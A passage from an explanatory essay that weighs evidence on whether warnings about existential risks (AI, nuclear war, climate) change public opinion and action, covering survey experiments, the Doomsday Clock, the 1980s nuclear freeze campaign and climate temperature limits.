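| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Highest after the fearful article |
| Intention to read or talk about the risks | Slightly higher after the fearful and hopeful articles than in the control group |

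The fearful article had its clearest effect on the highest and lowest ratings. About 9% of its readers gave the existential risk the highest rating, 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who gave it the lowest rating was a third of the control group's.

Average support for regulation was highest after the hopeful article, though the lead was small enough to be due to chance. Johanna attributes the article's performance partly to readers' belief that regulation would work and partly to their finding the article more credible. This fits Witte's model, in which a threat leads to action when people also see a remedy. Fear was also associated with more support for regulation, so the hopeful article seems to have made up for causing less fear by strengthening readers' belief that regulation would work.

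Support for a pause followed a different pattern, with fear associated with more support and hope with less. That makes sense, because a reader who has just learned of progress on safety has less reason to stop development. A campaigner would therefore want to choose a message's tone to suit the policy it promotes.

Nobody randomly assigned people to feel afraid or to believe in regulation, so these explanations rest on correlations within the experiment. The study also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of an article could have caused the difference, as a commenter on the forum pointed out. For example, the hopeful article described remedies that the fearful one left out. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

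Even so, the results count against the claim that people shut out warnings about their own extinction. The frightening article raised perceived risk, and its readers said they were more likely to look for more information. The claim and the results could both be right if people avoid such articles by never starting them, which survey participants cannot easily do.

### Readers and audiences before and after

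The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, tested real journalism in April 2023. It showed each of seven articles and videos about AI to a separate group of 50 Americans and asked them the same questions before and afterwards. For one question, people had to rank three events that could cause human extinction in the next century.

After an item from *The Economist*, 52% showed greater awareness of AI as a possible cause. The figure was 48% for items from CNN, CNBC and *Time* (an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky), and about 30% for an article and a video from Fox News. Yudkowsky's article raised the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction the most, by 11 percentage points. Concern rose after all seven items, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

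With only 50 people per item, the margin of error on the 52% is about 14 points, so most of the ranking could be due to chance. The Observatory suggests that trusted sources work better, since more than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. However, the items also differed in their arguments, speakers and length.

Longer articles tended to raise awareness more, which is the opposite of what limited attention would predict. But the pattern comes from a small number of articles, with some clear exceptions, and all participants had agreed to read to the end. Length is also a poor measure of the number of causes, because a long article can repeat one point many times.

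The tests had no control group. Someone who has just read about extinction by AI and is then asked to name possible causes of extinction can easily tell which answer the researchers expect. The Observatory also measured only immediate answers.

A more recent experiment has a better comparison. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans between January and May 2026, before and after they read packets of excerpts from published articles. Four packets gave neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, with or without words that attribute human qualities to machines. A fifth, called "Doomsday", warned of catastrophic risks and major harms to society.

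The Doomsday packet changed readers' views substantially, while the humanlike wording made little or no difference to answers on the same subjects, including loss of human control and the value of safety testing. A text's claims about danger therefore seem to matter much more than humanlike wording. But the Doomsday packet differed from the others in theme, tone and severity, and Hou and colleagues included it only to check that a single reading could change anyone's mind.

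Their analysis also left out people who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, so the result applies to careful readers.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after hearing a longer case at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

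The average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges, and of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because those figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, so the smallest possible rise in the median was 20 points.

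| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, as one would expect of people hearing the arguments for the first time. The apparent reversal among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.

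Self-selection is a serious problem for any wider conclusion. The attendees chose to come to an event about a book whose title predicts that everyone will die. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Another 40 attendees filled in only the first survey. If the least convinced left early, the real change in opinion was smaller than the measured one.

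Everyone at the event also heard the same thing, so the effect of the title's simple claim can't be separated from that of an hour of argument. The question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates on both occasions. Social pressure may also have affected the answers, although the polling was anonymous. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study.

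### One more link in the causal chain

One experiment on nuclear war comes closer to testing what an extra cause of death adds. Ingram (2023), in *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons how their governments should respond to a fictional nuclear attack. In the story, Ukrainian missiles hit targets deep inside Russia, and Russia then detonates three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people.

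Half of the participants in each country first spent a minute looking at two infographics about nuclear winter. These explained that soot from burning cities could block sunlight and cause famine, and gave estimates of the scale. According to the underlying research, five billion people could starve to death after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. Ingram also told participants that scientists disagree about the scale.

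| Support for a nuclear strike on Russia | Without infographics | With infographics |
|---|---|---|
| All Americans | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) |
| All Britons | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) |
| Democratic voters | 24.6% | 15.8% |
| Conservative voters | 33.3% | 22.3% |

Ingram describes these results as statistically significant at the 95% level, but an ordinary two-sided test on the counts gives p-values of about 0.08 for the United States and 0.15 for Britain, so neither national difference is significant at that level. With the two countries combined, support for retaliation was 21.0% without the infographics and 17.7% with them, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The information probably did reduce support, but only by about three percentage points.

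The larger falls among supporters of the governing parties call for caution. The number of Democratic voters who supported a nuclear strike fell by 30, while the number among all Americans fell by 27, so the number of supporters among other Americans rose by three. Democrats may have been more attentive to this kind of evidence, but when researchers compare many subgroups, some will show large differences by chance. The report had also not been peer reviewed, according to ScienceAlert.

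If the effect is real, it has more than one possible explanation. The infographics added a causal mechanism, but they also made the stated danger far worse. The informed group also answered extra questions about how people would die in a nuclear war, which may have made them think harder before reading the story. No group saw an equally large death toll without the mechanism, so it is unclear whether the mechanism or the number of deaths changed people's minds.

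The mechanism may matter. A person who wants to punish Russia may accept a high death toll there, but nuclear winter would bring famine to countries on every side, so retaliation could also harm the people ordering it. However, a few detonations would not cause a nuclear winter, so this argument holds only if retaliation leads to a much larger war.

Other evidence is consistent with this. *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, a summary by the anti-war campaign group World BEYOND War, describes two survey experiments from 2018. Americans' support for a nuclear strike fell when they read vivid information about the weapons' effects, and also when they read about an explicit risk of retaliation. The message about retaliation, like one about nuclear winter, gives people another consequence to weigh.

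### When alarm spreads but effort does not

All the studies so far relied on what people said. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) also gave participants a task. It tested 11 techniques on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, intended to cause negative emotions. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

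Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a fact about diet and emissions on social media. They could also work through up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each completed page, the researchers paid for a real tree.

The alarming message increased sharing more than any other technique, by 12.1% compared with the control group, but its readers completed fewer pages of the tree-planting task. It also reduced policy support among people who started with low or moderate belief in climate change. These people were a minority, since average belief was about 86 out of 100.

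The message was the best of the eleven at getting people to share, but a campaigner who wanted trees planted would have dropped it. Alarm may make people want to pass on a warning while leaving them feeling that one person's effort is futile, which would explain both results. Vlasceanu and colleagues consider this explanation but cannot confirm it.

The techniques that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so they may have reduced it by leaving people less of their survey time for the task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, but five of the other techniques appeared to increase planting. The same problem would arise in a fair test of longer messages with several causes.

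People who were willing to share the information planted more trees on average, including within the group that read the alarming message, so sharing does not seem to replace effort. A message can still raise one and lower the other, even though the same people tend to do both.

The task also has little to do with politics. Sorting numbers for a charity measures patience as well as commitment, and a person who gave up after three pages might still vote for a carbon tax. No technique improved on the control group at this task in the unadjusted results. The largest average gain in policy support was only 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, and it came from writing a letter for a child to read in the future, describing what the writer was doing about climate change.

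Other techniques may do better. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports a separate tournament that found some effective strategies. Telling people their own carbon footprint, a popular approach, did not change what they did. A footprint is a composite index that combines emissions from travel, diet, heating and other sources into one total. But it measures a person's contribution to a danger rather than the size of the danger, so this result may not apply to an index of existential risk.

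## The Doomsday Clock and the campaign to freeze nuclear weapons

The Doomsday Clock first appeared on the cover of the Bulletin's June 1947 issue. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband had worked on the atomic bomb, had thought of drawing the letter U, for uranium. According to CNN (2018), she chose a clock after hearing the scientists talk, because their urgency struck her most. She put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", as she said in a remark quoted in The Conversation, so the first setting was not a measurement of risk. Each later setting is a judgement about whether the world has become safer or more dangerous since the previous one.

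The Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, made that judgement himself until he died in 1973, when a board of experts took over. The board took its present form in a 2008 reorganisation, according to the page on the Bulletin's *Science and Security Board*. Its members have included physicists, climate scientists, a biodefence specialist and a retired air force general. They meet in June and November to discuss world events, consult a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, and announce the result in January.

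Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, said in a 2021 interview, reprinted as Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026), that the experts must "set aside all nuance" and decide whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same. The Bulletin can also move the Clock at any other time of year. According to an interview in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, it chose not to when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, because it had already taken the rising tension into account.

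For its first sixty years the Clock was mainly about nuclear weapons. The board added climate change in 2007, and later biological threats and AI.

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First setting |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty banning most nuclear tests |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | Faster arms race, new American missiles in Europe |
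| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War, treaty to cut long-range weapons |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korea's first nuclear test, climate change |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Collapse of a missile treaty, neglect of climate change |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Russia's war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Too little progress on any of the dangers, growing use of AI in war |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | More aggressive great powers, failing cooperation |

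The board announced the last of these on 27 January 2026, and the Clock still stood at 85 seconds in late September.

### Evidence of the Clock's effects

The Clock gets attention. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Annual Report* describes worldwide press coverage and a rise in newsletter sign-ups and social media followers after each announcement. Bulletin staff also brief campaign groups beforehand on how to use the Clock. In 2026 the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the Arms Control Association and others responded with emails, posts and opinion articles. This is a plausible route from attention to action, since such groups have members and demands of their own. But the report gives no figures for what people did after receiving the groups' messages.

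Attention also rises without the Clock. The Bulletin's readership surged in June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and one article about a possible American strike drew about 430,000 views over the year. The Bulletin's editor says such surges are common in a crisis. A jump in web traffic or searches after an announcement may therefore be due as much to the news as to the Clock.

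Politicians cite the Clock too. Ban Ki-moon, the former United Nations secretary-general, praised it in Seoul in September 2026 as a global benchmark for existential risk, The Korea Times reported. A government can also agree that the danger is growing and blame its rivals for it. In January 2023 the Kremlin expressed alarm at the new setting, according to a Reuters headline in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2023 Doomsday Clock mentions* (2023). Less than four weeks later, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

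Polls provide little evidence of the Clock's effect. Just after the January 2018 move, YouGov (2018) asked 4,535 American adults what effect they expected it to have on political figures. Their answers are guesses about politicians, so they can't show whether the public or the politicians changed their minds. In another YouGov poll, 46% of Americans thought a nuclear war involving their country was likely within ten years, and 37% thought it unlikely. Most were worried about living through one, and a majority believed that nuclear weapons make the world less safe, but they were divided on whether the United States should dismantle its own. Many people therefore already hold the belief the Clock is meant to spread without agreeing on a policy. The poll was not tied to an announcement, so it can't show what the Clock contributed to that belief.

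No known study isolates the Clock's effect on voting, protest, donations or government policy. The historical record can't show this effect either, because the board sets the Clock in response to political events. It has moved the hands away from midnight eight times, each time after relations had improved or governments had reached agreements. Clock settings and treaties would therefore correlate closely even if the Clock had no effect on policy. A researcher could learn more by giving one group the annual statement with the clock face and another group the same statement without it, then comparing how many people in each group signed a petition or wrote to a representative.

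### Clock settings and death rates

In a paper published by the Bulletin, Samuel Justin Sinclair and David Silbersweig of the American hospital group Mass General Brigham compared past Clock settings with US statistics on deaths and mental health. When the Clock was closer to midnight, death rates were higher for Alzheimer's disease, suicide, accidental injuries, and disorders related to alcohol and drugs. They were lower for cancer, HIV and diabetes.

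These correlations cannot show that the Clock caused anything. Since 1991 the hands have moved towards midnight in every change but one, so anything else that rose or fell steadily over those years will be correlated with them. Alzheimer's deaths rose partly because the population aged, and HIV deaths fell because better drugs arrived in the mid-1990s. Treating the correlations as causal would also imply that the Clock protects people from cancer and drives others to suicide, which is implausible.

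There are also fewer distinct observations than the number of years suggests, because the board changed the setting only twelve times between 1991 and 2025, often leaving it the same for years. National death statistics don't show whether the people who died knew or cared about the Clock's setting. Even if fear of catastrophe does harm health, wars and elections could cause that fear and also affect the Clock.

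Sinclair called the work a first step "with the inherent limitations thereof". Smaglik (2025), in *The Doomsday Clock's Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being*, went further and wrote that the study shows existential stress may play a role in health. The study did not measure anyone's stress about existential risk. A better test would look for a change in the days after an announcement, compared with the same days in years when the clock's hands did not move.

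### Criticisms and the replies to them

The most common complaint is that nobody can check the setting. The journalist James Ball asked in the New Statesman where the Clock's formal method was and whether anyone had peer-reviewed it. Critics on the right suspect that political views shape the setting instead. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020) blames an "overwhelmingly liberal interpretation of world events" that treats the United States as the main source of instability. If the Clock had a published formula, critics could at least identify which weights they disputed.

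The essay in The Conversation accepts that the Clock is subjective and imprecise, but defends it as a metaphor, not a risk assessment. It says governments that want to rank dangers should carry out national risk assessments, which score each threat and lead to plans for the worst. This defence is reasonable for a clock face with two hands, but harder to apply to a change from 89 seconds to 85, because such a precise figure looks like a measurement and the Bulletin's scientific reputation encourages people to read it as one.

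Another objection is that the Clock mixes dangers that unfold at very different speeds. A nuclear war could kill millions within an hour, while warming does its damage over decades. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said in 2016 that this "grab bag of threats" can paralyse people, who may do better with smaller tasks such as preventing accidental nuclear detonations. Bronson answers that no specialist understands every danger, so the board brings specialists together to argue. This doesn't explain how they weigh slow dangers against sudden ones.

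The psychologist Steven Pinker noted that mixing the two left the Clock further from midnight in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, than in the much calmer year of 2007. The crisis was over within two weeks, and the hands never moved. Rabinowitch explained settings like this by saying that the Clock should reflect basic changes in a continuous danger, not the ups and downs of international politics. His rule is coherent, but it means that the Clock may not move when people most need a warning.

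Critics also point out that the Clock has little room left to move toward midnight. Ball compares it to a scale from 1 to 100 that never drops below 99, and the comparison is accurate, since even 17 minutes is only about 1% of a day. The board can keep moving the hands closer without reaching midnight if it makes each move smaller. If every future move removed a tenth of the remaining time, the Clock would still show about ten seconds after twenty moves. But smaller moves are harder to care about. The three minutes the board took off in 1995 were 18% of the time then left, while the four seconds it took off in 2026 were less than 5%.

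The clock's nearness to midnight also makes the alarm feel permanent. DT Next's *Mobilising fear* argues that constant talk of apocalypse can dull people's sense of danger, or help politicians who thrive on fear. It points out that during the Cold War the American government encouraged fear of a Soviet attack, and worried citizens built shelters while military budgets grew. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), the reporter felt no need for the reminder, with so much bad news already. Bronson says that she gets complaints about frightening children as well as thanks from people relieved that someone has acknowledged the danger. These messages reveal little about people who stopped listening, and research is divided on whether repeated warnings wear people out.

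### Eighty-five seconds and the statement behind it

Ball also says that the Clock doesn't empower anyone, because 90 seconds sounds like too little time to do anything. This is true of the setting, but less so of the statement that the Bulletin publishes with it. In its 2026 statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists proposed four groups of measures:

- The United States and Russia should resume talks on limiting their arsenals, and all nuclear states should avoid destabilising missile defences and keep to the moratorium on explosive tests.
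- Governments should prevent the creation of "mirror life", synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones and which might escape natural controls on their growth. They should also make it harder to use AI to create biological threats.
- The US Congress should restore support for renewable energy.
- The United States, Russia and China should discuss limits on AI in their armed forces, especially in the command of nuclear weapons.

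Earlier statements also proposed remedies. The 2020 press release carried by Common Dreams (2020) called for lowering the alert status of nuclear weapons, limiting their modernisation and starting talks on cyberwarfare.

The statement runs to more than a thousand words. Readers learn, for example, that three conflicts in 2025 involved nuclear powers and threatened to escalate. It also describes how some of the dangers interact. AI could help someone design a pathogen and could flood public debate with false information, while nationalist autocracy makes it harder for governments to cooperate on any of these dangers. But readers can't tell how much each danger contributed to the clock's four-second move toward midnight. If governments banned mirror life tomorrow, nobody outside the board could predict how the clock would change.

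The statement's detail also gives opponents more to dispute than the clock setting alone, which names nobody. A Republican reader who fears nuclear war may still reject the statement's accusation that President Trump is waging war on renewable energy.

Almost all of the statement's remedies are for governments. One sentence near the end tells citizens to insist that their leaders act, but it doesn't point them to a petition or a vote. The statement therefore answers the charge that the Bulletin offers no solutions, but it gives most readers no part in them, and those who want to do more have to find a campaign group.

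### One demand in place of a treaty

In the early 1980s the American campaign to freeze nuclear weapons offered people exactly that. Arms control was then a subject for specialists. The SALT II treaty, which American and Soviet leaders signed in 1979 but the US Senate never approved, limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and later to 2,250. It also set lower limits of 1,320, 1,200 and 820 for different combinations of these weapons, mostly missiles carrying several warheads. Few voters could have judged whether these limits were good ones.

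Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed something much easier to explain. In her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* (1980), she asked the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with new missiles and aircraft built mainly to carry them. She explained how this would work in a longer argument, but the demand was short enough to fit on a badge, and supporters called it "the freeze".

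| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Referendums in three state senate districts of western Massachusetts | All three approved a freeze |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | More than 150 towns backed it |
| 12 June 1982 | Rally in New York | Up to a million people, on the highest estimates |
| August 1982 | House of Representatives | Defeated by 204 votes to 202 |
| September to November 1982 | Referendums in ten states | Nine approved it and Arizona rejected it |
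| May 1983 | House of Representatives | Passed by 278 votes to 149 |
| October 1983 | Senate | Set aside by 58 votes to 40 |

The New York rally took place during a United Nations session on disarmament and was one of the largest political demonstrations in American history. About 60% of voters backed the freeze across the state referendums and those held in dozens of cities and counties. Marching and voting are actions rather than survey answers, although voting for the freeze took little extra effort for people already at the polls. Support also crossed party lines. Massachusetts voted for Ronald Reagan on the same day that its western districts first approved the freeze.

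None of the votes bound the government. The House passed its resolution only after weeks of debate and amendments that made the freeze depend on later reductions. Three weeks later it voted to fund the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that a freeze would have stopped. Members could support both the freeze as a popular phrase and the new missile because the resolution did not force them to choose.

The simple demand also hid disagreements. Polls usually found that around 70% or more of Americans favoured a mutual freeze, but support dropped sharply when interviewers suggested that the Soviet Union might cheat or keep an advantage. Reagan raised both concerns, and argued that a freeze would lock in Soviet superiority and leave Moscow with no reason to accept reductions. Supporters could reply by pointing to satellite monitoring and the rough equality of the two arsenals, but this required the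 technical detail that the slogan left out.

The freeze did not decide the 1984 presidential election either. Walter Mondale, who supported it, lost 49 of the 50 states to Reagan. Many people who wanted a freeze evidently cared more about something else, such as the economic recovery.

### Historians on Reagan's change of course

Reagan began his presidency with a large military build-up, but in December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Historians disagree about how much the freeze campaign contributed to this change.

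Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, gives the freeze campaign much of the credit, along with the mass protests in Europe. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, told Wittner in an interview that the White House took the freeze seriously as a threat to funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. Reagan's language also softened as the movement grew. In April 1982 he told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them, and the next month he proposed talks on deep cuts in long-range missiles.

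Paul Lettow argues instead that Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for decades and followed his own plan to build up American strength and then bargain from it. Beth Fischer, a political scientist, dates the change to January 1984, before Gorbachev came to power. She attributes it largely to the shocks of the previous autumn, including a NATO exercise that Soviet officers may have mistaken for preparations for a real attack. Frances FitzGerald argues that Reagan's 1983 plan for a missile shield in space was partly a way to take the issue away from the freeze movement, so the movement's pressure may have helped produce a new weapons programme.

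The timing supports a limited version of Wittner's claim. The campaign peaked in 1982, when the administration faced an election and needed Congress to fund its missiles, so the campaign could credibly have affected Reagan's language and the opening of talks. Jeffrey Knopf, who studied protest and American arms policy, also found that public pressure helped bring the government into negotiations. The content of the 1987 treaty is much harder to trace to the campaign. By then the movement had faded, Reagan could not run again, and the Soviet leader was willing to accept terms that his predecessors had refused. The treaty also eliminated a class of missiles, whereas the campaign had asked for a freeze.

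### A hundred million viewers

On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Roughly 100 million Americans watched. The film shows ordinary families before the attack and then their injuries, radiation sickness and hunger. It proposes no policy, though its makers say in the closing text that they hope nations will find a way to prevent such a war. In the months around the broadcast, people on both sides of the freeze debate expected the film to change public opinion, and the Reagan administration sent the secretary of state, George Shultz, to answer questions on air immediately after it ended.

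Researchers found much less change than either side had expected. William Adams and colleagues interviewed Americans just before and after the broadcast and found hardly any difference in their views on arms policy. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that the film influenced how much people thought and worried about nuclear war more than what they wanted the government to do. Studies by Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak did report some effects on viewers' beliefs about surviving a war and on their willingness to take part in antinuclear activity, but that willingness was an intention rather than an action.

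This does not prove that the film failed. Weeks of publicity preceded the broadcast, so people interviewed beforehand had already heard a good deal about its message. Most Americans already supported a freeze, which left few to persuade. People also chose whether to watch, and viewers may have differed from non-viewers. Even so, the pattern resembles the results of many survey experiments, in which a vivid warning raises concern more than it raises policy support.

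President Reagan saw the film in advance at Camp David on 10 October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Fischer counts this among the autumn's shocks. But in the same entry, Reagan concluded that America must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. That conclusion could justify either more missiles or more talks, and he pursued both over the next four years. The Bulletin still considers it an open question whether such films inspire activism, and *Introduction* (Drollette, 2026) presents a set of its essays on the subject.

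### A warning and a demand

The Clock and the freeze were both simple, so simplicity alone can't explain why the Clock has mostly produced headlines while the freeze produced marches, referendums and a vote in Congress. An obvious difference is that the freeze gave Americans something to ask for, whereas the Clock's setting from 1981, "four minutes to midnight", only indicated how great the danger was. A voter in Wisconsin could read the freeze question, vote yes and learn the result that night. *The Day After* was vivid, detailed and very widely seen, but like the Clock, it had no demand attached.

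This fits the theory that fear leads to action when people can also see a remedy, but the comparison covers a few cases that differ in many other ways. The freeze had thousands of local organisers, state laws that allowed referendums, new missiles to oppose, and an administration whose officials had talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. The Bulletin is a publisher with annual expenses of about $3.5 million. If campaigners in 1982 had gone door to door with clock faces and asked people to vote for arms control in general, they might have done nearly as well.

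The campaign paired its demand with a warning. Doctors toured the country describing what a single bomb would do to the city where they were speaking, and the freeze gave frightened listeners something to do about it. The warning and the demand matched because both concerned the same two governments' nuclear weapons. The Clock now covers four kinds of danger, and no single demand would reduce them all. A group that uses the Clock's setting of 85 seconds to midnight to recruit supporters has to choose one danger and explain why its remedy should come first.

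## The temperature limit in climate politics, and the ozone hole

Climate campaigners can use the temperature limit as both a measure and a demand, because scientists can check how much the world has warmed and nearly every government has joined a treaty that states the level at which warming should stop. The ozone hole, a more vivid symbol, became famous almost thirty years before that treaty, around the time governments agreed to cut the gases responsible.

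### How danger became a temperature

In the 1992 United Nations climate convention, governments promised to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" but did not define "dangerous". *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes the later search for a number to define it. Researchers proposed greenhouse gas concentrations, ocean heat and sea level, but the favourite was the Earth's average surface temperature compared with its level before industrialisation.

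Temperature had practical advantages as an indicator. Thermometer records go back to the nineteenth century, and heat waves, heavy rain and melting ice all get worse as the average rises. But the average doesn't show regional differences, and the Arctic has warmed several times faster than the world as a whole.

The economist William Nordhaus suggested in the 1970s that 2°C of warming would take the climate beyond anything in the past few hundred thousand years. European Union ministers adopted 2°C as a limit in 1996, and the UN climate conference of 2010 made it a formal goal. Small island states wanted 1.5°C because rising seas threatened their land. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The lower figure looked like a rhetorical aspiration at the time, according to Asayama and colleagues. Campaigners began to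 treat 1.5°C as the safe limit in 2018, when the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published a report on it.

*‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) describes the 1.5°C and 2°C limits as policy benchmarks, which governments chose largely because of economic harm and the need to protect vulnerable people. Neither limit marks a point at which extinction begins. Warming of less than 1.5°C already kills people, and nobody has shown that civilisation would collapse at 2.1°C.

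### From a temperature to a budget and a pledge

A temperature limit became more useful to governments once scientists found that peak warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. That makes it possible to calculate a *carbon budget*, the amount the world can still emit:

B = (L − T − N) / k

B is the remaining budget, L is the limit, T is the warming so far, N is the further warming expected from other gases, and k is the warming that each tonne of carbon dioxide causes. In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate of k was 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63. On the best estimate, a tenth of a degree corresponds to about 220 billion tonnes, or five and a half years of emissions at 40 billion tonnes a year. Across the likely range, it corresponds to between four and nine years of emissions.

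The budget also depends on how much risk people will accept. The IPCC estimated that, from the start of 2020, the world could emit 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, or 400 billion for a two-in-three chance. At 40 billion tonnes a year, the larger budget would last until the middle of 2032 and the smaller one until the end of 2029. Anyone who builds a countdown clock has to choose which odds to use, and few people who see the clock will know which odds it is based on.

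Governments have never agreed on how to share the carbon budget. Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own pledge and renews it every five years. The IPCC's 2018 report gave governments dates to aim for. In its pathways to 1.5°C, global carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Britain wrote the 2050 date into law in 2019, and many other countries adopted it. The UN Environment Programme calculated in 2025 that warming would reach 2.3 to 2.5°C this century even if countries fulfilled every pledge.

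The limit therefore influenced how countries worded their targets and gave critics a way to measure the shortfall. But each country still had an incentive to leave the cost to others, and the same incentive caused most of the student groups in the threshold games to fail.

### Vital signs in place of one goal

In October 2014 the political scientist David Victor and the astrophysicist Charles Kennel argued in *Nature* that governments should drop the 2°C goal. They called it "effectively unachievable" and said it let politicians "pretend that they are organising for action", according to the environmental news site edie. Kennel added in a University of California press release, *Ditch the 2C warming goal* (2014), that diplomats negotiating for a temperature goal "do not know what they are signing up to", because countries can't tell from the goal what they have to do.

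They wanted governments to track several "vital signs", including the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, the heat in the oceans and temperatures at high latitudes. Live Science's *Climate Controversy* reports Victor's scientific argument that most of the extra energy goes into the oceans and so does not show up in air temperature. Surface warming had slowed since 1998, so surface temperature seemed to understate the problem.

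Defenders of the limit replied within days. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf (2014), in *Limiting global warming to 2 °C*, wrote that the arguments against it "don't hold water". Dickinson College's *Ditch the 2°C limit?* maintained that average temperature is a reasonable indicator of climate risk. Governments had taken years to agree on 2°C, and the post called a proposal to reopen the question "an invitation to inaction". This focal-point argument holds that a flawed number everyone has accepted may be more useful than better ones that would require new negotiations.

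Victor and Kennel's scientific argument weakened when 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a new record for surface temperature. Ocean heat is also an awkward target, because the oceans would keep warming for centuries after air temperatures stopped rising, so a government that did everything right would see no improvement. Their political argument has held up better. A carbon budget converts the 2°C limit into a total for emissions, but a minister still can't work out from it how many coal plants to close.

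In the Paris Agreement, governments kept the temperature goal and added a second one that is easier to plan for, a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century. The World Meteorological Organization now reports every year on a set of climate indicators, including ocean heat, sea level and ocean acidity. Officials therefore have something like the vital signs, although newspapers usually lead with the temperature.

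### Nine planetary boundaries

In 2009, Johan Rockström and colleagues published *A safe operating space for humanity*, the most developed alternative to a single limit. They named nine processes that keep the planet stable: climate, biodiversity, land use, fresh water, flows of nitrogen and phosphorus, ocean acidity, airborne particles, the ozone layer, and pollution by new substances such as plastics.

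For each process, researchers choose one or more measurable variables and set a boundary at the cautious end of the range in which serious harm might begin. In the 2015 version, the range for carbon dioxide is 350 to 450 parts per million, so the boundary is 350. The atmosphere passed that level in the late 1980s. Risk rises once a boundary is crossed, but it doesn't mean that collapse has begun.

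The planetary boundaries framework is a dashboard with some features of a multi-variable model, since its creators also describe how the boundaries interact. Clearing a forest, for example, releases carbon, destroys habitats and changes rainfall. The framework gives no probability of catastrophe, but it does produce a headline number, the count of boundaries crossed. Researchers reported in 2023 that the world had crossed six of the nine, and a further assessment in 2025 raised the count to seven. The count gives every boundary the same weight and doesn't show how far each has been crossed. If governments halved nitrogen pollution but it remained just over the boundary, the count would not change.

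Governments have adopted the planetary boundaries framework mostly as a general aim. A UN panel on sustainability endorsed it in 2012, but the final declaration of that year's Rio summit left it out after some developing countries objected that it might restrict their growth. A 2022 European Union law sets a goal for people to live well while staying within planetary boundaries by 2050. Swedish and Swiss environmental agencies commissioned studies to convert the global boundaries into national shares, which requires a decision about fairness that cannot be derived from the science.

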